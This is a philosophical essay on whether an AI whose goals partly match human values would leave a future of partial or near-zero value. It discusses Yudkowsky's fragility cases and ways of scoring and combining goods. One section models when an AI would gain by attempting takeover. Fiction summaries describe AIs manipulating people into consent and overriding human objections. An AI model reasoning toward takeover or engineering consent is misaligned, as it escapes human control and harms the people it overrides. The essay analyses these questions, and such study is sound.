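# Partial overlap between AI goals and human values: partial value or almost none?

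## The question and how the worth of a future is measured

An AI's goals partially overlap with human values if it pursues, for their own sake, many but not all of the things people want, or pursues some of them in an altered form. Philosophers and writers on AI safety disagree about how good the future would be if such an AI became powerful enough to determine it. Partial overlap is harder to judge than either extreme, an AI with exactly the right goals or one whose goals have nothing to do with people, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

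An AI might want there to be happy, curious, friendly minds but not care whether their experiences have happened before. It would then search for the best afternoon that a group of such minds could have and run it repeatedly on every computer it could build, for as long as the stars last. The minds would not be bored, because they would not remember the previous runs. This case adapts one from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), in which a mind that has almost all human values, but lacks boredom, replays a single experience until the end of time.

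On one view, this future is worth almost nothing because value is fragile, meaning that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values has little value by the right ones. On the other view, value degrades gracefully, so if the AI has most of the list right, the future is good roughly in proportion to how much it has right. Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than the title of his essay, since he holds that some single losses, though not all, would leave the future "null". *In Praise of Boredom* identifies sympathy, boredom and consciousness as things whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. Losing most of the value is different from losing all of it, and neither claim is worth arguing over until someone defines a unit for measuring value.

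### Ends, means and utility functions

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two senses of "want". A terminal value is something wanted for its own sake, while an instrumental value is wanted for what it brings about. In his example, a man whose sister has pneumonia wants to save her life, which is a terminal value, and wants to give her penicillin, which is an instrumental value. If he learned that penicillin would kill her, he would no longer want to give it to her, but he would still want to save her.

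Variety can be valued as a means or for its own sake. An engineer who tries forty designs for a bridge wants variety as a means, so she stops trying others once she has found the best design and builds it. The AI with the repeated afternoon explores in the same way and stops for the same reason. People seem to want some novelty for its own sake, though not in everything. For example, nobody wants to get bored of breathing.

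Decision theorists make the distinction between terminal and instrumental values exact with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. To find an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that action and adds up the results. An action with an 80% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 20% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 8, so a maximizer, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, prefers it to a sure 7. The utility function represents terminal values, while instrumental values follow from the probabilities and change when the agent's beliefs change. An AI that learned to understand human boredom perfectly would make better predictions about people but have the same utility function as before.

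That is why many writers do not expect intelligence alone to supply a missing value. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He argues that the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts, since a system might plan superbly and still lack an ability needed to grasp those facts fully. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open how likely any method of building AI is to produce one that lacks a particular value.

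The "right" values cannot simply be what people want today, because those wants are often muddled. Yudkowsky remarks that people do not know their own values and can only work them out through error-prone effort. The usual standard is therefore a person's values on reflection, those she would endorse after learning more and thinking longer. By this standard, the AI in the opening case may have left nothing out, since people might conclude on reflection that a happy afternoon is as good the billionth time as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, list a similar case among the ways a prosperous future could go wrong. In their case, a world of nearly identical lives, each tuned for the highest wellbeing, could lose almost all value if diversity matters morally. They take no side on whether it does. Two people might also end up with different values even after reflecting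 for a very long time, which would leave two standards for judging the future.

### Three kinds of imperfect overlap

The repeated afternoon is an example of omission. The AI's utility function leaves out a value that belongs on the list, so the AI doesn't pursue that value for its own sake. It can still produce the value by accident or as a means to something else.

Mis-weighting is a different fault, in which a value is present but has the wrong weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of future decision-makers who let some suffering persist, perhaps out of respect for autonomy, when suffering ought to count extremely heavily. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI and a person both value joy and disvalue agony, and a future contains one minute of agony for every hundred minutes of joy. If the AI lets one minute of joy cancel one minute of agony, it scores that future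 at +99. If the person thinks it takes a thousand minutes of joy to make up for a minute of agony, they score it at −900.

In a distortion, the AI has the value but a slightly wrong concept of it. Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well: pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or a list of goods that also includes things such as knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these accounts lead to much the same choices today, since money, education and health help people on any of them. The choices could differ for a civilization that can design new kinds of beings. If the third account is correct and an AI has learned that wellbeing is only pleasant experience, it might fill the future with beings in permanent bliss who know nothing and have no friends. This mistake could go unnoticed as long as the accounts lead to the same choices.

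Omission, mis-weighting and distortion overlap. An omission is a mis-weighting with a weight of zero, and the repeated afternoon could also be described as a distorted concept of a good life, applied to each afternoon but never to the whole life. The labels are still useful because they distinguish what the AI will do about a value. If the value is mis-weighted, the AI will produce some of what is valued wherever that takes few resources, whereas if it is distorted, the AI may work very hard on something that only resembles it.

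### Reading a fraction off a gamble

Calling one future "half as good" as another may not mean anything. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as ten, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. The zero of a utility scale is also a convention. Multiplying every number in a utility function by three and adding seven changes the ratios between the numbers but not the agent's choices. The ratios have meaning only once someone fixes two points on the scale.

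Moorhouse and MacAskill give the value 0 to extinction, which they define as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A future without humans in which an AI keeps billions of happy minds running does not count as extinction if those minds matter morally. They give the value 1 to a best feasible future, one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. On a well-informed forecast, only about one possible future in ten thousand would be better than that.

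Futures between extinction (value 0) and the best feasible future (value 1) are valued by comparing them with gambles. A future has value *p* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a lottery that brings about the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The lottery's expected value is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. For example, a future worth 0.5 is as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

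Suppose someone applies this to the repeated afternoon. She prefers a lottery with a 90% chance of the best feasible future to the afternoon, but prefers the afternoon when the chance is only 1%. She adjusts the odds until, at 20%, neither option seems better. The afternoon is then worth 0.2 by her values, or a fifth as much as the best feasible future, with extinction counted as zero.

The same method can give negative values to futures that are worse than extinction. It compares certain extinction with a lottery that gives the best feasible future with probability *q* and the bad future otherwise. If the two are equally good, then *q* + (1 − *q*) × *v* = 0, where *v* is the value of the bad future, and so *v* = −*q*/(1 − *q*). If *q* is 50%, for example, the bad future has a value of −1. In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the worst feasible future a value of −1 on some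 moral views and −10,000 on another. On that last view, certain extinction is better than a lottery with even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst future and the best future otherwise.

Not every moral view fits on the scale. A view has to rank any two prospects or call them equal, without the ranking going in a circle. It must also meet two more technical conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity means, roughly, that if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence means that mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison does not change which side is better. Someone who finds a world of great art and a world of great kindness incomparable violates the first requirement, and someone who thinks no amount of happiness could make up for a single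 case of torture violates continuity. Views that are not only about outcomes can still fit. For example, someone may rank all futures and also believe that she must not break a promise to reach a better one.

A person might refuse a lottery that includes extinction because she dislikes staking everything on a draw, not because she values the alternative highly. The definition doesn't separate these two reasons, so her caution shows up as a higher value for the sure future. Readers who regard goodness and willingness to take risks as different matters can reasonably object that the scale combines them. Still, using the scale does require each side to say what it would give up.

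Both views have uncomfortable implications. Suppose a believer in graceful degradation thinks the AI got nine tenths of human values right and puts the repeated afternoon at 0.9. He must choose the afternoon over a lottery with an 89% chance of the best future humanity could feasibly reach and an 11% chance of extinction. A believer in fragility who puts it at 0.001 must prefer a 0.2% chance of that best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of countless happy, friendly minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who think most of the likely futures fall far short of the best, face a similar problem. They call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5, and near-best if it is worth more than 0.9. A 60% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is worth at least 0.54, so it beats every future that fails to be mostly great, including many that would strike most people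 as wonderful. They grant that this is not intuitively obvious, but argue for it.

The scale measures a future's value relative to the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with war gone and nature restored. In their illustrative table, it scores 0.8 on two moral views and 0.0001 on a third, for which value keeps growing with the resources a civilization uses. Someone who gives each view a one-third chance of being right could average the scores to get about 0.53 (the essay prints 54%). They warn against reading much into such an average because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views, an assumption they regard as arbitrary.

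A future can score near zero because it contains hardly anything worth having, or because it contains a great deal that is still tiny beside what was possible. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* describes the first kind, a dull and pointless future whose loss nobody would mourn. The common-sense utopia, which scores 0.0001, is the second kind. Two people who both say that partial overlap leaves "almost no value" may therefore be making different claims, and evidence for one need not support the other.

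### Takeover and learning are separate questions

How good a future would be under an AI's goals is a separate question from whether the AI would try to seize control. The two are easy to confuse because value fragility comes up in arguments about both. A small calculation shows that the second depends on the AI's own preferences and its chance of success. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and a world that people continue to run is worth *v*. If an attempt would succeed with probability *p*, its expected value to the AI is *p*, so the AI gains by trying whenever *p* is greater than *v*.

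If takeover is so easy that *p* is 0.999, even an AI that is 99% satisfied with a human-run world gains by taking over, because it could then get the last 1%. This argument depends very little on fragility. In principle it also applies to an AI with excellent values, which might take control by means that people could accept and then use it well. When takeover is hard, the AI's satisfaction with a human-run world matters much more. With *p* at 0.3, an AI with *v* at 0.05 attempts takeover, while one with *v* at 0.99 does not. Fragility can lower *v*, but *v* depends on how the AI would judge a future built to human taste, which is the reverse of the question about the repeated afternoon. The calculation also leaves out any reluctance the AI may have about lying or violence, which could hold it back even when the calculation favours takeover.

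The dispute about partial overlap is over how much value the future would lose if an AI's goals differed somewhat from human values. Whether an AI would acquire human values is a separate, mostly empirical question about training. It has two parts, since a system can accurately represent what people value without being motivated by it. Two people can agree that an AI without boredom would ruin the future but disagree about whether a system trained on human writing could lack boredom, or agree that a gap is likely but disagree completely about whether it would matter.

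## Taking away one value at a time: boredom, real reference, experience, consent

Yudkowsky makes two claims in *Value is Fragile*, and the second is about partial overlap. The first is that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with "metamorals", roughly the standards people use to revise their morals. He illustrates this with a universe of paperclips. The second, narrower claim is that losing just one value would, in some cases, leave the future without value. He supports it with three imagined minds, each of which has nearly everything people care about but lacks one thing.

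He holds that there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, but he doesn't say how many. He also grants that some values could be left out harmlessly, so his opponents gain little by finding one. They have to argue that the minds in his own examples would not ruin the future.

He expects a future that lacks one human value to be permanently dull, because good things exist only where something that values them acts to bring them about, and a mind that lacks a value has no motive to restore it. He doesn't object to strangeness, and would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he could not share.

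Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) suggests that people might want to be friends with an alien species if it had evolved just sympathy, boredom and consciousness. If this is right, an AI could differ from people in hundreds of ways and still make something worthwhile, provided it had those three qualities. Yudkowsky works out only boredom in detail there.

### Endless replay

The first of the three minds lacks only boredom, and it would make a future like the repeated afternoon. According to Yudkowsky, an activity becomes boring when it no longer teaches anything new, so every repeat of the afternoon is stale.

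Yudkowsky considers plenty of repetition harmless, though. He exempts very low-level activities, such as breathing or the switching of transistors, because more interesting activities depend on them. He also exempts very high-level ones, such as thinking or changing one's mind in response to evidence, because each allows an immense variety of particular thoughts. He thinks people should look for novelty at the levels in between. A chess program that could feel might enjoy every game as a new one, then watch its own code run and notice that it performs the same few steps each time. Yudkowsky thinks it should keep enjoying the games.

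Boredom therefore has settings, and an AI could have the concept but get them wrong. Suppose it counts two runs of a video game as different whenever the pixels are a slightly different shade. Its civilization would play one level forever in changing colours, which humans would still consider repetition. If it instead counted runs as the same when humans would find them different, its people might drop every game before they became any good at it. Both AIs have a distorted form of boredom rather than none, and it is not obvious that the second distortion would be nearly as bad as the first.

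### Would a good optimizer get bored anyway?

Some critics think that designers don't need to build boredom into an AI, because any competent agent will have it anyway. An agent that keeps doing the same thing tends to get stuck, so one that has to do science or build spaceships will need to explore, whatever its final goal. A mining robot would keep digging where there is gold, but it would abandon a line of research that had stopped producing results. On this view, human boredom is a rough biological version of the same rule.

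The usual model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Suppose a player has a billion pulls to use on ten machines. One machine pays a coin on 60% of pulls and the other nine pay on 50%, but she doesn't know which is which. If she tests each machine a thousand times, she uses 10,000 pulls, a thousandth of one percent of her total, and gives up about 900 coins compared with playing the best machine from the start. The best machine will have paid about 600 coins and the others about 500 each. Luck would hide a gap that wide less than once in ten thousand attempts, so she has no reason to play the other nine machines again.

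A player who liked variety for its own sake would keep switching machines. She would lose a tenth of a coin, on average, whenever she pulled a worse one, and would think the variety worth the loss. The two players want different things, but they behave alike for the first 10,000 pulls, which is perhaps why their motives are easy to confuse.

An AI can't be sure that there is no eleventh machine, and when the future is long, even a slim chance of an improvement is worth pursuing. Suppose it plans 10²⁰ runs of its favourite experience and sees a one-in-a-million chance that another search would find something 1% better. The expected gain is 10²⁰ × 0.01 × 0.000001, or 10¹² runs' worth of value. It would therefore be worth giving up as many as a trillion runs to search, which is one hundred-millionth of the total. The AI can search in one small place and apply the result everywhere else. Yudkowsky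 expects a paperclip maximizer to do the same, devoting fewer resources to the search for better methods as the returns fall.

He explains the human case by evolution. Exploring helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so natural selection gave them a liking for novelty. People now enjoy novelty even when it isn't useful, much as they enjoy sex while using contraception. A designed mind need not have that history.

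The objection is stronger if the AI has rivals, because an agent whose competitors keep changing cannot settle on one strategy. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge traces human values to Malthusian competition, the struggle that follows when populations grow to the limit of their resources. If competition once produced curious creatures, competition among AIs might do so again. But an AI powerful enough to determine the whole future has no serious rivals. Even an AI with rivals would need new ideas only where novelty helped it compete, such as in engineering and strategy. It could do original research while giving all its happy minds the same experience.

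### Does the billionth run add anything?

A classical utilitarian can accept all of this and still deny that the future is ruined. She values a future by its total happiness minus its total suffering, so the order and variety of happy moments matter only if they affect how those moments feel. Suppose the best afternoon contains 10 units of happiness and a varied civilization averages 8 units per afternoon. A trillion replays of the best afternoon then contain 10 trillion units, while a trillion afternoons in the varied civilization contain 8 trillion, so she would conclude that the AI without boredom has done better than people would have.

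Her sum assumes that each replay adds a new experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues for Duplication, the view that when two brains go through exactly the same states, there are two experiences that feel exactly alike. He calls the opposite view, that there is a single experience occurring in two places, Unification.

His ethical argument is that if Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no agony, and torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. He also thinks the universe is probably infinite, given the cosmological evidence. In that case, every possible human brain state would occur somewhere regardless of what anyone did, and if Unification were true, nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure.

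He adds an argument about evidence. People believe that the faint radiation left over from the early universe is about 2.7 kelvin because their instruments show that figure. In a universe large enough to contain every possible experience, somebody also sees a faulty reading of 3.1. Such readings are rare if the true temperature is 2.7, so seeing 2.7 is good evidence for it. If identical experiences merged into one, the experience of seeing each possible reading would occur exactly once whatever the true temperature was, so a person's own reading would not be evidence of the temperature.

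Bostrom's reasoning applies to repeats at different times as well as to simultaneous copies. He finds it absurd that a brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered states that some other brain went through millions of years ago. He found one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagines surgeons swapping two identical brains piece by piece across an operating table. Zuboff concludes that one person must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that there are two matching streams of experience throughout, whatever one says about which person is where.

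An AI that wants each run to use few resources faces a complication. Bostrom imagines slicing a conscious computer lengthwise by pushing a sheet of insulation through every wire. He argues that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because only then could the two halves compute different things if they received different inputs. Doubling the thickness of a computer's wires would therefore not double the number of happy afternoons. If the insulation is imperfect, there can in some cases be a fractional number of experiences.

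None of this settles what an extra experience is worth. A contributor to the forum thread *are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life* accepts Bostrom's argument about copied minds but denies that there is an objective answer to whether one should want the second copy. Suppose the first afternoon is worth 10 and each later run is worth 90% of the one before. The total then approaches 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 however long the AI continues, which is about one part in 80 billion of the varied civilization's 8 trillion. If repeats kept their full value, the replay would be worth more than the varied future, so how we judge Yudkowsky's best-known example depends almost entirely on how much we think repeats are worth.

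Pain makes the discount harder to defend. Few people would say that the billionth identical hour of torture hardly matters, so someone who says this about bliss has to explain the difference. She might say that variety is a separate good, belonging to whole lives or whole worlds, and that the replay lacks it. That is plausible, but each run could then keep its own worth, and the future would be much poorer than it might have been but not empty. To call the future "null", she has to hold that repetition takes away the worth of the runs themselves.

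### Feelings with nothing behind them

Yudkowsky's second mind has almost the full specification of the feelings people most enjoy, but it lacks the idea that those feelings should be about something outside it. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things.

He says that the mind has become its own experience machine. The phrase comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank with electrodes in her brain. She could seem to write a great novel or make a friend, and while in the tank she would believe it was real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. For example, they want to do certain things, not just experience doing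 them.

Declining Nozick's experience machine shows that a real life is better than the imitation, but not that the imitation is worth nothing. Nozick's subject has an ordinary life to go back to, whereas the scale used here compares the machine with extinction. A person who would never plug in for fun might well plug in if the alternative were death, which would place the machine somewhere above zero. A hedonist, who thinks that only the quality of experience makes a life go well, would place it near the top.

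Yudkowsky's stated reason for the harsher verdict is that the future is boring and repetitive, since the mind's sense of incredible novelty is false. This brings in boredom again, so a cleaner case would make the illusions really varied, with a different imaginary discovery every day and no two imaginary friends alike. I suspect fewer people would find that future worthless, and those who did would be objecting only to the lack of real reference.

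How much value is lost also depends on which things are unreal. Two people who fall in love inside a simulated city love someone who exists, even if the city doesn't. An AI that simulated the surroundings but kept the companions real would leave out much less than one that gave each mind a separate dream full of imaginary people, though both could be roughly described as not caring whether experiences are real.

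### Discoveries with no one to enjoy them

The third mind, the reverse of the second, values every part of a good human future except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky calls this worthless, arguing that a universe without anyone to witness it might as well not exist.

A universe without experience is the hardest of his cases to resist. Classical utilitarians, who had no objection to the replay and little to the experience machine, give it a value of exactly zero. So do many people who reject utilitarianism but think art and knowledge matter because of what they mean to somebody, which would make consciousness a condition of other goods. A few philosophers hold that beauty or knowledge has some value even if no one is ever aware of it, and they would value this future at slightly above zero, but most others would consider it no better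 than extinction.

It is unclear whether this case can arise. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether something could make discoveries in this way without being conscious, and that consciousness still confuses him. The AI in the example doesn't *value* experience, but it might still have it. If certain kinds of thinking come with experience, an AI that did enough of that thinking would fill its future with experience by accident. The experience might not be pleasant, since nothing in the AI's goals would make it so.

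### Happiness without consent

Yudkowsky lists choosing freely among the things he hopes a good future will contain, but he doesn't claim that a future without it would have no value. Two pieces of fiction are more useful here than the essay.

The first is *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), written under the name Iceman. In TV Tropes' summary, a programmer called Hanna builds an AI, Celest-A.I., to run an online game based on the television series *My Little Pony*. Its goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI invents a way to upload human minds into the game permanently, which destroys the body. Hanna has required it to get people's consent before uploading or altering them.

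Her rule leaves out what makes consent valuable. The agreement doesn't have to be informed, and saying the right words is enough. The AI may not coerce people, but it may arrange their circumstances until they agree. It gets one businessman, Lars, drunk before it asks him. After an unhappy month as a pony, Lars learns that the AI could have changed his mind so that he liked his new life. He demands to know why it didn't lead him to ask for that, then realizes that it has. This AI has a distorted form of respect for consent, whereas a simpler machine would have had none.

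The uploaded people are healthy and don't age, and they have friends, lovers, work and puzzles that suit them. The AI creates ponies to keep them company, and the essay *varieties of doom* describes these ponies as full people with comparable moral worth. Boredom, experience and much of real reference appear to have survived as values.

The story has a second, separate flaw. As the AI spreads through space, it turns whatever doesn't meet its programmed definition of a human into computers, destroying alien species in the process. That is terrible, but it follows from caring about too few kinds of being. An AI could respect every human's consent and still destroy the aliens, or manipulate every human and leave the aliens alone.

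Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009) isolates consent better. An AI wants people to be happy and must obey 107 precautions, including never wanting to lie or tamper with anyone's mind. It decides that specially created partners could make men and women happier than they can make each other, so it creates those partners, breaks up every marriage between men and women, and moves the two sexes to separate worlds. It also ends ageing, heals injuries and prevents lethal violence. When a man named Stephen Grass tells it that he doesn't want any of this, the AI replies that it understands, can predict all his arguments and knows how people would have wished it to be programmed, but was not programmed to care. One precaution makes it shut down once 90% of humanity has asked for its death. This soon happens, but the new arrangements remain in place.

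Stephen is sick with horror at the end, and the story gives him good reason to be. Yet several readers commented that they would choose its world over the present one. The forum post *my favorite depiction of utopia* includes both stories in a list of "utopian (or utopia-adjacent) worlds", and *varieties of doom* calls Iceman's quasi-utopian. According to TV Tropes, some readers miss Iceman's warning because the world inside the game is so appealing. These few reactions from science fiction readers are weak evidence of what people in general would think on reflection. Still, it is hard to imagine anyone but a utilitarian including the replay of a single moment in a list of utopias.

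The difference probably arises because consent often limits how one person may treat another, and breaking that limit once need not spoil what happens afterwards. Stephen really was betrayed, but he can still build a house, learn physics and make friends. If the AI had stayed, it might have kept overriding him whenever it saw a gain in happiness, and the loss would have grown with every decision. Iceman's version is worse in this respect because the manipulator never leaves. If someone else arranges a person's every choice, she may only feel that she runs her own life, and her independence is then no more real than a discovery in the experience machine. People who consider self-direction central to a good life will rate that future low. Most others will think the missing value makes the future wrong and much worse than it should have been, but still worth well above zero.

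### What the four omissions can establish

Yudkowsky picked his cases because they end badly, and the AI researcher Katja Grace has complained that such omissions are hand-picked. Hand-picked cases can support his claim, which needs only a few fatal losses to be true, but we can learn little from them about an AI whose errors nobody picked. Suppose, for illustration, that human values consist of twenty items and that losing any one of three particular items would ruin the future. An AI missing one item at random would have a 15% chance of ruining it, and an AI missing five would have a 60% chance. Someone who saw only the three fatal examples would not know which of these probabilities was relevant, or whether three was the right count.

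All three of his minds have lost a value completely, rather than giving boredom 80% of its proper weight or being slightly mistaken about which experiences are real. The verdicts also rest on intuitive reactions to futures that last for billions of years and fill galaxies, which people have no practice judging. Agreement about a universe without experience is still wide enough to count as some evidence. But people who have thought carefully about the replayed afternoon disagree about how to value a repeat, and no description of the AI can settle that question.

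## Do goods add up or multiply?

People who agree about which value an AI lacks can still disagree about how much the future loses, because they combine goods in different ways. If goods add up, a future without one of them loses only that good's share, but if they multiply, losing one can make the others worthless too. Most people who call a universe without experience worthless also value art, knowledge and friendship, but only if somebody experiences them. A weighted sum cannot express this view, because it makes such a universe worthless only if experience has all the weight and the other three goods have none.

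### One missing good under different rules

Suppose, for illustration, that a good future needs five equally important things: happiness, friendship, knowledge, freedom and variety. Each is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as in the best feasible future). An AI creates a future that scores 1 on each of the first four. It doesn't care about variety, which scores 0.05 because a little arises by accident.

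The simplest rule is a weighted sum. Each score counts for a fifth, so the future is worth 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.05) = 0.81. If we multiply the five scores together, the future is worth 0.05. On the lottery scale, someone who adds the scores would keep this future rather than take a gamble with an 80% chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Someone who multiplies them would give it up for the same gamble with only a 6% chance of the best future.

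Economists have a formula that covers a whole range of rules, which they use, for example, to describe how labour and machinery combine in production:

V = (Σ w·x^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here each *x* is a score, each *w* is its weight, and the weights sum to 1. The formula raises every score to the power ρ, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. The number ρ can be anything up to 1. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily more of one good makes up for less of another. At ρ = 1 the elasticity is infinite and the formula is the weighted sum. At ρ = −1 the elasticity is 0.5 and the formula is the weighted harmonic mean, which for this future is 1/(0.8 + 0.2/0.05), or about 0.21. As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes the weighted geometric mean, which is the product of the scores, each raised to the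 power of its weight.

| Rule | Variety at 0.5 | Variety at 0.05 | Variety at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (σ infinite) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| σ = 2 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Geometric mean (σ = 1) | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (σ = 0.5) | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Plain product | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |

A future with no variety is worth nothing if σ is 1 or less and something if σ is greater than 1. But its value rises gradually as σ passes 1, reaching only 0.09 at σ = 1.1. Even at σ = 1, which gives the geometric mean, a trace of variety scoring 0.001 raises the value to 0.25. An AI that omits a value from its goals may still leave a trace of it in the world, so someone who uses the geometric mean needs to know how much is left before calling the future ruined.

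If the AI gets variety half right, the elasticity hardly matters, and the results range only from 0.83 to 0.90. So people who disagree about the elasticity disagree mostly about omissions and severe distortions, not about slightly wrong weights.

The elasticity also determines whether the AI could make up for the low variety by providing more of the other four goods. Suppose those goods could rise above their usual maximum of 1. With a weighted sum, each would have to rise by 24% to bring the future back to full value. At σ = 2 each would have to rise by 43%, and at σ = 1 each would have to more than double. At σ = 0.5 no increase is enough, because the value stays below 0.25 as long as variety is at 0.05.

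The plain product, which is not in this family, is much harsher than the geometric mean. If one of five goods halves, the plain product also halves, but the geometric mean falls by only 13%. The plain product also depends on how finely someone divides the list. Suppose friendship scores 0.7, and someone replaces it with two entries, friends and family, that each score 0.7. The future's score is now multiplied by 0.49 instead of 0.7, although nothing in that future has changed. The geometric mean avoids this because the two new entries share the old weight.

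### Five random factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to explain how a single flaw could remove most of the value of an otherwise great future. In the model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so every extra factor halves the average value of the future. With five factors, the mean is about 0.03, three quarters of futures fall below 0.034, and only one in a thousand exceeds about 0.48.

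MacAskill and Moorhouse treat 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future, but they define that future as the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 in this model. If 0.64 counts as 1, the average future is worth about 0.05, and about one in 160 is worth more than half as much as the best. With three factors instead of five, about one in 23 would be. The five-factor average is consistent with *Better Futures*, in which MacAskill (2025) expects a future where humanity survives to achieve less than 10% of the best feasible value. That agreement doesn't support the model, since he and Moorhouse chose the number of factors for illustration.

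The model draws every factor at random, so it fits a civilization that isn't aiming at a good outcome. An AI whose goals partly overlap with human values would pursue most of the factors on purpose. If four factors are perfect and the fifth is random, the product averages 0.5 and has only a 5% chance of falling below 0.05. The product collapses only if one factor is near zero or many factors fall short. Five factors at 0.9 multiply to 0.59, while twenty multiply to 0.12. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example of a collapse caused by one factor, with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The scores average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021. Without the 0.03, they would multiply to 0.71.

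The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that if the future's value is the product of hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth something like 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. If the factors are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, 66 would be enough. But nobody has a principled way to count the factors, and the result depends on using the plain product. If the same random factors are combined by an equally weighted geometric mean, the average future is worth 0.40 with five factors and never less than 0.36 with any number. Anyone who argues from the number of things that could go wrong has to explain why each should scale the value of the whole future, and not just its own share.

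The result also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. If all five always took the same value, a civilization that got freedom right would also get friendship and variety right. The mean product would then be one sixth, more than five times higher, although no single factor would be better on average. An AI's errors could easily be correlated in this way if they had a common cause, such as a poor grasp of what people mean. More of one good could also mean less of another, since resources used for four goods are not available for the fifth, and the mean product would then be lower than in the independent case.

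### Reasons to multiply

Some goods multiply by definition. For a total utilitarian, the value of a population is the number of lives times their average wellbeing, so a trillion lives with zero wellbeing are worth nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite this view as an example of multiplication, noting that even a cosmically large future could have almost no value if it were filled with the wrong kind of beings.

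Happiness, freedom and diversity are not related in that way, because none of them is a quantity of another. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that they might still multiply, since a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of ideal, and so could one with a wide variety of happy engineered drones. These judgments are plausible, but they are compatible with any of the rules in the table, including a weighted sum that gives the missing good a large weight.

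They also draw an analogy with wealth. Individual wealth roughly follows a lognormal distribution, the lopsided pattern that appears when many independent factors multiply, and people who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. But factors like talent, timing and luck are causes of wealth, and how they combine to produce a fortune doesn't show how friendship and knowledge combine to make a life good.

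Their best example is a person whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression or chronic pain. They suggest that this person's wellbeing may be closer to that of the median life than to that of the best lives. The example shows that one problem can greatly reduce wellbeing. However, most people would put the median life well above zero, while multiplying by a factor near zero would bring the total close to zero. Pain is also bad in itself, not just the absence of a good, so someone who thinks goods add up can explain the example by subtracting a large amount for the pain. Bad things are harder to account for by multiplying, because two negative factors would produce a positive result.

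### Organic unities

Philosophers have argued about this for more than a century. G. E. Moore, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), held that some wholes, now known as organic unities, have a value different from the sum of the values of their parts. His standard example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. The awareness and the object are worth a great deal together, but the object has little or no value if nobody is ever aware of it, and awareness alone isn't worth much, since people are aware of all sorts of dull things.

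Moore distinguished a necessary part of a good thing from a necessary means to it. A painter may need a brush, but the brush is only a means, whereas a viewer's awareness of the painting is part of the valuable whole. An AI could therefore make paintings without brushes and lose nothing of value, but if nobody saw the paintings, most of the value would be lost, however efficiently the AI painted.

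The same question applies to lifetimes. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, observes that the simplest way to value a life is to add up the values of its days, which is the kind of assumption Moore warned against. Someone who follows Moore could think that each run of the repeated afternoon was excellent but that the whole series was poor.

*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle, and Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends the view that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features. Someone who holds this view can answer Moore's example by counting "seeing something beautiful" as a single feature, so that neither the seeing nor the beauty has to account for the value by itself.

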